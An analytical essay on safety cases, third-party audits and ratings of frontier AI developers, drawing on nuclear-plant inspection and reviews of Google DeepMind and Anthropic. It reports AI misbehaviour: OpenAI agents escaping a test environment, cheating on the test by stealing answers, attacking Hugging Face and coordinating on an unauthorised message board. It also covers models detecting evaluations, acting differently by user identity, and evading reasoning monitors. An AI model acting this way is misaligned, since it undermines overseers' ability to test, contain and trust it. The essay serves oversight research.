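Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than careless authors. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The bias can then spread to the regulator, who reads an argument the developer has framed instead of trying to break the system. Leveson proposes that reviewers try to show that the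 system is unsafe.

Some engineers reply that confirmation bias should then be visible elsewhere. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who help certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it badly. A message in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment whether or not the rules call them a safety case, and assessors treat them the same way.

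These replies make it less likely that the term "safety case" does any harm by itself. They are weaker evidence that assessors are unbiased, since people seldom notice their own confirmation bias and it could be equally common in civil aviation. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

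Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reject some other criticisms of them because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a case only after they have finished the system. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that researchers have not established whether most safety methods work or are worth their cost, so critics should ask the same questions about the alternatives to safety cases.

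Researchers could test Leveson's claim by planting 20 faults in a system, asking half of a group of engineers to argue that the system is safe and the other half to argue that it is unsafe, and counting the faults each half reports. They would also need to count false alarms, because an engineer who sets out to prove a system unsafe can always find something to object to, much as an investigator can find a PCI DSS violation at almost any company. Objections are informative only if the assessor says which of them would change the decision.

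### Nuclear inspectors and a top-rated plant

Expert assessors have judged substance at American nuclear plants for more than four decades. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years when the oil spill commission studied it as a model.

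An inspection team has about 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are staff from other companies' plants who join for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing their report. *Changing Business as Usual* notes that INPO deliberately avoids checklists in its reports.

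At a June 2003 meeting of advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, INPO vice president George Felgate explained what the teams look for. According to the NRC's transcript, the teams watch operators rehearse an emergency in a simulator. They check not only whether operators complete the procedure, but whether they stop when something unexpected happens or carry on without understanding it. If a plant planned to switch off a safety system for 10 hours and took 12, the team asks why, even if the regulations allow 12.

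INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent get a 1, 40 to 50 percent get a 2, and 10 to 15 percent get a 3 or 4. A 5 means the plant must shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, its president reads out every grade in a private room to the chief executives of all the nuclear companies. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to immediately explain why. The industry's insurer can also see the grades and charges lower premiums for plants with better grades.

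INPO has shown it can be tough on a member. In the 1980s its inspectors found pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff slept on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

The nuclear companies fund INPO, and their executives sit on its board, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial. The companies do have a strong motive to police one another, since an accident at any plant would damage them all. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over INPO's first 30 years, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO's contribution is hard to isolate.

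In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had corroded the steel, and only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident.

In *Davis Besse Assignment*, his 2006 notes for students on MIT OpenCourseWare, the nuclear engineer Andrew Kadak wrote that the Davis-Besse plant held an INPO 1, the top grade. He concluded that INPO did not have an effective evaluation programme. One plant is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it does show that a plant with deep-seated management problems could get the top grade.

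Felgate said INPO's inspectors had identified probably more than half of the organisational failings that led to the damage, including poor use of lessons from other plants and a lack of rigour among engineers. "We did not put it all together," he told the advisers. Each finding had looked tolerable by itself, so INPO never sent the plant's owner a strong warning. INPO responded by analysing its data more thoroughly and giving more weight to management and leadership.

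The plant's written assurances had also gone unchecked. Lew Myers, the chief operating officer of the company that ran Davis-Besse, told the same meeting that plant owners had earlier given the NRC a safety evaluation in which they promised to inspect reactor heads at every refuelling shutdown. Finding a cubic inch of boron, a sign of leaking coolant, was supposed to trigger a detailed analysis. Davis-Besse never wrote that promise into its procedures, and neither the NRC nor INPO noticed. Myers had also said in 2002 that quality assurance staff recorded the head as thoroughly cleaned in 2000, although "it was obvious" that the person responsible had never gone to look (NRC, 2002). An assessor could have found the evaluation's logic sound and still missed the mistake without asking to see the inspection procedure or the reactor head.

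One of the NRC's advisers asked why anyone should trust INPO to fix a problem it had missed along with everyone else. Felgate agreed that INPO would have to prove itself.

### The first safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. The cyberattack template and the work of Buhl and colleagues both appeared that autumn. They were proposals and worked examples, and no developer had to defend a real release with them.

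In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. The company's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

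In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) followed Leveson's advice and tried to show the model was not safe to deploy. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company had said the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

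Google DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers' most important objection was that people have caused severe harm without hiding anything, and they gave two examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

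The strength of this objection depends on what counts as severe. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update meets it, with losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the dollar threshold. Another Google DeepMind paper had described severe harm as harm to humanity, and both incidents may fall short of that standard. The reviewers still found a real gap, because readers can't judge whether a model is incapable of severe harm without knowing what the term means.

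The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked expert stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but the reviewers thought they gave only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use. The reviewers also recorded many departures from a notation for safety cases, and one of them had co-written the guidance for that notation. These faults of form don't necessarily invalidate the argument, but a false assumption about what supervision prevents would.

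### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders see its evidence. In 2025 it published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its Claude models will autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted draft and agreed (METR, 2025).

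The next review was more critical. METR (2026) again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, this time for Claude Opus 4.6, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was evaluation awareness. If the model behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, the results were weaker evidence of its ordinary behaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

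At about the same time, METR began examining Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took the survey apart:

- The key question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent and one who thought it was 1 percent would have ticked the same box.
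- Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, but did not do the same for those who had given the reassuring answer. Misunderstandings that made the model look dangerous could therefore be corrected, while those that made it look safe would remain.
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

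METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all the research itself, and that this speedup could be dangerous too. An assessor who checked only form would have found a claim backed by a survey with a unanimous result.

METR judged that Anthropic's conclusion was right but that its evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without that outside evidence (METR, 2026).

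### Did any review change a decision?

METR therefore rejected an argument without rejecting the model. Barrett and colleagues found important gaps in a case and came close to rejecting it outright. They said that with closer contact, they could have sent it back early and asked for the missing information.

None of these reviews stopped or delayed a release, because the models were already in use. METR began its official review of the automation argument in March 2026, when Opus 4.6 was already public, and gave Anthropic the finished version on 27 April. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If it was only research, they judged it by a stricter standard than it was written to meet.

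METR's criticism did have a smaller effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, and published two reviews, one of the original report and one that assumed the correction.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review of the automation argument. It did not, and METR hopes to limit such veto rights to the removal of sensitive details. Until then, readers can't be sure that the published reviews are typical, since a developer could block the harshest ones. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared.

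Outside review is not yet routine either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites an older criticism that safety cases depend on the surrounding regulatory culture to have any value. The NRC could keep Peach Bottom closed until its owner produced a better plan, but an AI developer whose safety case fails an outside review can currently publish the criticism and carry on.

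METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach partly answers Leveson's objection because the developer no longer frames the argument, but the assessor still depends on the developer for access.

AI agents could make paper safety easier to produce. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that an agent working inside a company could distort its own safety case, or make it too complicated for the person approving it to follow. It proposes testing whether decision-makers understand the case. For example, an assessor could take away the document and ask the executive who signed it which assumption worries her most and what evidence would make her withdraw the model.

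## How frontier AI developers are audited and rated now

Reviews like METR's, in which outsiders question a developer's evidence, are still rare. Most comparisons of AI developers start from documents that the companies publish. The most important is the safety framework, a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to write such frameworks. When SaferAI, a research non-profit, scored the frameworks, twelve companies had kept the promise and six had not.

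### Scoring what companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the twelve documents against risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 25 percent if it gives sparse details, and 75 percent or more if it describes the practice thoroughly. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an optional one ("we may consider").

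Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion gave 54 percent, which the researchers present as proof that companies could do much better without inventing anything new. But only the text counts, so a company could get close to 54 percent by copying its rivals' best paragraphs and changing nothing else.

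Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can check whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could earn a high mark for promising an outside audit, then choose an auditor without the expertise to do it, or break the promise altogether. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to share test results. None of the 65 criteria measures an outcome. A promise is even weaker evidence than the process indicators in a card industry audit, which at least show that a procedure exists.

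Three companies stood out on the criterion for external audits.

| Company | Score for external audit | What its framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Yearly outside audits of compliance with the framework, and outside advice on tests and safeguards |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly yearly outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of compliance with the framework |

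SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its 90 percent. But it is still an awkward position for a rating organisation, much like an audit firm advising the clients it audits.

The order of the scores is also odd. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, although OpenAI's promised stress tests come closest of the three promises to outcome validation, because they could show whether the safeguards work. A reviewer limited to procedure could approve Anthropic's paperwork without learning whether its safeguards work. However, OpenAI promised to bring in outsiders to test safeguards if it thought this necessary and if good testers were available.

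Internal audit was rarer, and seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0 percent on it. All twelve scored 0 percent on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, so Anthropic was not unusual in keeping a right to veto METR's review.

### Has Anthropic's review become more substantive?

Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. That summer, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Anthropic with outside checks of its procedural compliance and outside reviews of its risk reports. The reviews can deal with substance, as METR's did when it rejected the evidence behind Anthropic's claim about automated research.

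Outsiders can question Anthropic's evidence more deeply than before, but one of the index's reviewers still wrote that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint." The new version of the policy also weakened one of its central promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and now says it will consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

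The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios led its coverage with this finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes its index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Staff gather the evidence from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in the domains they know best.

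| Domain | Indicators | Example of what an indicator covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities |
| Current harms | 9 | How its main model scores on safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether its framework sets measurable thresholds |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether it monitors and controls the models it uses internally |
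| Governance and accountability | 4 | How good its whistleblowing policy is |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether it has signed the EU's code of practice for AI |

Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

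The institute says the current harms domain covers demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes. By that description, 9 of the 37 indicators (24 percent) measure outcomes, and they determine a sixth of the overall grade. A stricter count would exclude four of the nine, because watermarking and protection against tampering are safeguards that a company installs, and the indicators for privacy and military use largely concern policies. The remaining five, which are four benchmarks and the record of serious incidents, make up 14 percent of all indicators. If an expert weighted the domain's nine indicators equally, these five would account for about 9 percent of the overall grade (5/9 × 1/6).

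Companies score on most of the other indicators by publishing, promising or testing something. They score on one by answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey, and on another by endorsing a public statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The institute's website lists ways companies can raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a full framework or a whistleblower policy. The advice is sensible, but a company that wanted only a better grade could also use it as a list of boxes to tick.

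The index includes a useful check on its own process indicators. As well as rating how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy and how good the policy is, it rates how the company has treated people who spoke up. The reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising it.

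The institute can't make the same comparison for most safety practices, because companies control what they disclose. It says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. The panel also found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Outside testers examine some models before release, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them, and other companies reveal little about whether their testers are free to publish.

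### How far the two ratings agree

The companies below appear in both ratings.

| Company | Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's framework score | SaferAI's external audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 75% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 10% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 10% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 10% |

The two ratings rank the companies in almost the same order, but this is limited evidence that either is right, because they are not fully independent. The institute's own experts set its grades, but it took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI. Both ratings also rely heavily on what companies write about themselves, so misleading company documents could distort both.

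How Google DeepMind and Meta rank against each other depends on which evidence a rater counts. SaferAI scores Meta slightly higher because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments to model threats and monitor released models, while Google DeepMind's uses more optional wording. Ratings that also count research and published test results put Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, another independent rating, gave it 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

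Small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts had graded each domain, two of them could have raised its overall grade to a C+ by each changing one grade from C to C+.

### Ratings based on tests

Some newer ratings test the models directly. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks the safeguards of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers treated all four identically and measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get each one to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. This measure is much closer to outcome validation than checking whether the company has a misuse policy, and people outside the field can understand the unit it uses.

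Another tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in early December, measures how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks by themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between models and says that those with freely downloadable weights did worst.

Results like these are hard to combine into one grade for a company that offers several models. If one model did well and another badly, an average would describe neither, and someone looking for a model to misuse can choose the weaker one. Tests of particular models also reveal little about how a company guards its research systems or supervises unreleased models, which an auditor with access to the company could examine.

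### Auditing a company against its own framework

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, considers a type of audit that would use such access. An independent reviewer would check whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The paper divides the design into six questions:

- Who could conduct the review?
- What information could the reviewer consider?
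- How could the reviewer assess compliance?
- What could the company or the reviewer disclose to outsiders?
- How could the findings guide decisions about developing and releasing models?
- When could reviews take place?

For each question, the paper sets out a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. A company can therefore choose different levels for different questions, for instance by giving the reviewer wide access but publishing little. Two companies could both truthfully say they had passed a compliance review even if one review was far more thorough than the other.

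According to the paper, reviews are likely to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure staff and outsiders that they are doing so. The paper also warns that a reviewer with access to confidential systems could leak information, that the work costs money, and that a critical report could damage the company's reputation. Practices from other industries could reduce these problems but not remove them. People who rely on a review may also mistake compliance for safety.

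That risk is greatest when the framework is vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Suppose one company promises to consider a pause when a model becomes dangerous, and another promises to pause within seven days. The first company complies even if it discusses a pause for ten minutes and carries on, while the second breaks its promise if it pauses on the ninth day. A reviewer who checks only compliance would pass the first company and fail the second, even though the first is more dangerous.

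Companies might respond by promising less, much as Chilean officials avoided auctions because auctions gave auditors more steps to criticise. Ratings give companies the opposite incentive, since SaferAI awards more marks for firm commitments. Which incentive is stronger will depend partly on the consequences of breaking a promise.

### State and European rules

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover their internal use of models, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Violations of a precise framework are easier to prove, so the law gives developers some reason to write vaguely, though $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size.

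*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the law's logic. Companies know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. This approach avoids detailed requirements that might soon be out of date, but it depends on someone being able to verify the claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

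California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, 2026). Developers must also publish a framework, update it yearly and release a report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. The law sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results.

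The coalition describes the auditor's job as verifying that a company follows the law and its own safety protocols. This is mainly a check of compliance, so an auditor could reach a favourable conclusion without deciding whether the protocols reduce the danger enough. The developer must get the audit and presumably pays for it, so the auditor may have the usual reason to keep the client happy. Publishing a bad report would let customers, journalists and regulators put pressure on the developer.

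The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill, expects reputation to keep auditors honest, as in financial auditing. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But KPMG, which the coalition also names among the firms that stake their reputations on their audits, survived the scandal over its use of leaked inspection lists.

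California has since turned to regulating the auditors themselves. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Registration could exclude the least competent firms and give the state a way to discipline the rest. The working groups' standards will largely determine what an auditor must conclude.

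Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 instructs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. It does not yet create any audits of developers.

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which Stelling and colleagues say requires them to send the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The AI Office is a regulator, so unlike an auditor hired by the company, it has no client to lose. But a regulator can still end up checking only the document, as Dixon-Burnett warned about financial supervision in Britain.

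### The White House accord

The rule with the nearest deadline is a voluntary one. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies later accepted:

| By the end of | What each company has promised |
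|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up a team of its own that watches over the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards for the controls, and to try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is complying |

Auditors have a more ambitious task under the accord than in Illinois. Outside auditors or evaluators are supposed to assess whether a company's safety controls work, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune. That depends on outcomes, which an auditor could hardly assess by reading policies.

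The arrangements around the auditor are much weaker. Each company hires its own auditor. The internal team is meant to deal with any risks the auditor finds, and the board committee oversees the team's response. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that ignored a bad report would break its promise but not the law. The companies have also set no deadline for completing the audits. They have until the end of December to hire an auditor and until the end of January to set minimum standards for their controls, so a company can choose its auditor before it has decided what will be audited.

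Desai objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding assessor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her objection is still strong, because the Gujarat trial and the history of card industry audits both suggest that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor.

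Audit firms are developing products for this market. AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced a combined service. It includes a SOC 2 examination, which leads to the kind of certificate that LiteLLM obtained through Delve. Assessors also run technical tests on the AI agents every three months, which should at least keep the certificate closer to the current version of the product.

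### What the ratings had said before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report says the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. It was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

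The incident is a useful test of the ratings because the experts graded OpenAI without knowing about the attack. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and Axios reported the new grades on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

They had ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for risk assessment, narrowly ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also got a C+. SaferAI had given OpenAI's framework the highest score for classifying known risks, partly because it listed several dangers from autonomous models separately, including the danger that a model might undermine its safeguards. The agents got around OpenAI's controls even though the framework named this danger.

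The text of the index identified OpenAI's handling of unreleased models as a weak point, but someone who looked only at the scorecard would have learned that OpenAI was the best of the nine at assessing risk. The index noted that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's models only after a period of broad use inside the company, which left that period "largely unassessed". The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate such risks before broad internal use. The warning did not exactly predict what happened, since the agents escaped from a test and not from everyday work.

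The index had little information about this part of the company. Its survey had 16 questions on whistleblowing but only three on internal use of models. On the risk assessment indicators, companies earn credit for testing dangerous capabilities and for describing how they draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI was doing this when the agents escaped. These indicators do not cover whether the company can contain the model during the test. The closest indicator, on monitoring and controlling models inside the company, belongs to the existential safety domain. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+ in that domain, and the other seven companies did worse.

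OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it was not running them in the test environment, where they were needed. An auditor who asked whether the company had such guardrails could still have truthfully ticked the box. Target's auditor could have done the same for its intrusion detection, which raised an alarm that Target ignored. To discover that OpenAI's guardrails were missing, an auditor would have had to examine the test environment, which a review limited to released products would leave out.

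OpenAI's report also dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, before the index's cut-off. A rating based on public documents could not have reflected this. METR had studied the risks from agents inside OpenAI and three other companies, but its study covered only February and March. After the attack, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how the agents had coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

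One incident is weak evidence against a rating. If the index's ranking had nothing to do with safety and all nine companies were equally likely to have such an accident, the chance of it happening at one of the top two would be 22 percent. OpenAI may also run more tests of this kind than lower-rated companies, which would give it more chances to have an accident. The index had also described even the strongest companies as far from adequate, so it had not called OpenAI safe.

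The next edition can count the attack under the indicator for serious incidents, which also covers how a company responded. That indicator includes only incidents that have become public, so if another company's agents escaped in the same way and nobody outside found out, that company's grade would not drop.

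## Applying the remedies to frontier AI ratings

Suppose a rating of AI developers includes the item "the developer tests for dangerous biological capabilities before release". The item is meant to indicate that a released model won't help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose also that a developer's new model really could give that help. The developer could still meet the item without forging anything.

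| What the developer does | Why the result means little |
|---|---|
| Tests the model with its refusals switched on | A low score may show only that the model declined to answer |
| Allows one attempt per question and no tools | Users will try many times and let the model search the internet |
| Tests an early version | Later training may add abilities |
| Asks about textbook biology | The answers don't show whether the model can guide practical work |
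| Tests on the day before launch and sets no threshold | No result would delay the launch |

A small team with two weeks to go might do all five in good faith, because they are quick. A rater working from published documents would tick the item every time.

The rating organisation could tighten the wording, for instance by requiring tests of the final version with refusals switched off. This takes almost no effort and would help, but each new clause only rules out a shortcut that somebody has already noticed.

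### When the model notices the test

An auditor can't easily surprise a developer with the date of this test, because the developer decides when to release the model. But the auditor can keep the questions secret and choose at the last minute which version to test. After the release, the auditor could also open an ordinary customer account and repeat a random part of the test, much like the back-checks in the Gujarat trial. That would catch a developer that sold a different version from the one tested.

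Such a check is cheap, but it comes too late to stop the release. The developer may also ban the tester's account for asking about weapons, so someone there would have to know about the test, just as someone at a bank knows when testers covertly attack it.

A bigger problem is that the model may recognise the test even if the company doesn't. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model can learn to spot tests without anyone intending it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did, though they too often mistook real use for a test.

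Models also respond to who seems to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports experiments from Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that changed only the user's apparent identity. The researchers presented Claude with 280 user identities, one at a time, through the places where Anthropic's coding tool normally keeps details about its user. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented colleagues of those people, a quarter were celebrities from other fields, and the rest represented the general public. Claude was given the same tasks for each identity.

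With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. These average shifts are small, but some individuals produced much larger ones. On borderline harmful requests, the task closest to the biology item, Claude was 7.3 points less likely to be suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, than of the general public, and it gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and gave substantive help 13 points less often.

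A biology test that a researcher runs under their real name could therefore overstate or understate the help a stranger would get. The experiments don't show that models hide biological knowledge from testers, since two of the four tasks measured only Claude's predictions about itself.

Auditors may not be able to detect such shifts by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the main comparison on 24 models, Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of them. Some older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of cases, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 percent, yet their behaviour still shifted. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being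 evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Auditors can't simply adjust the score for evaluation awareness, because the error can go in either direction. A model that suspects a test might hide its abilities. As Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, it might also comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. They found patterns in models' internal activity associated with test awareness, and steered models towards or away from that awareness to see how their behaviour changed. An auditor could repeat the biology test this way, but only with access to the model's internals.

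### Should auditors sample models unawares?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors can't rely on test environments alone and must also sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the identity study, is unconvinced by sampling random conversations. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Scientific American (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

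Steinhardt's objection is especially strong for biological weapons, because serious attempts to make them are rare. Suppose one conversation in a million involves such an attempt. An auditor who read 100,000 random conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one, and would invade the privacy of many users. Before a release, there are no customer conversations to sample.

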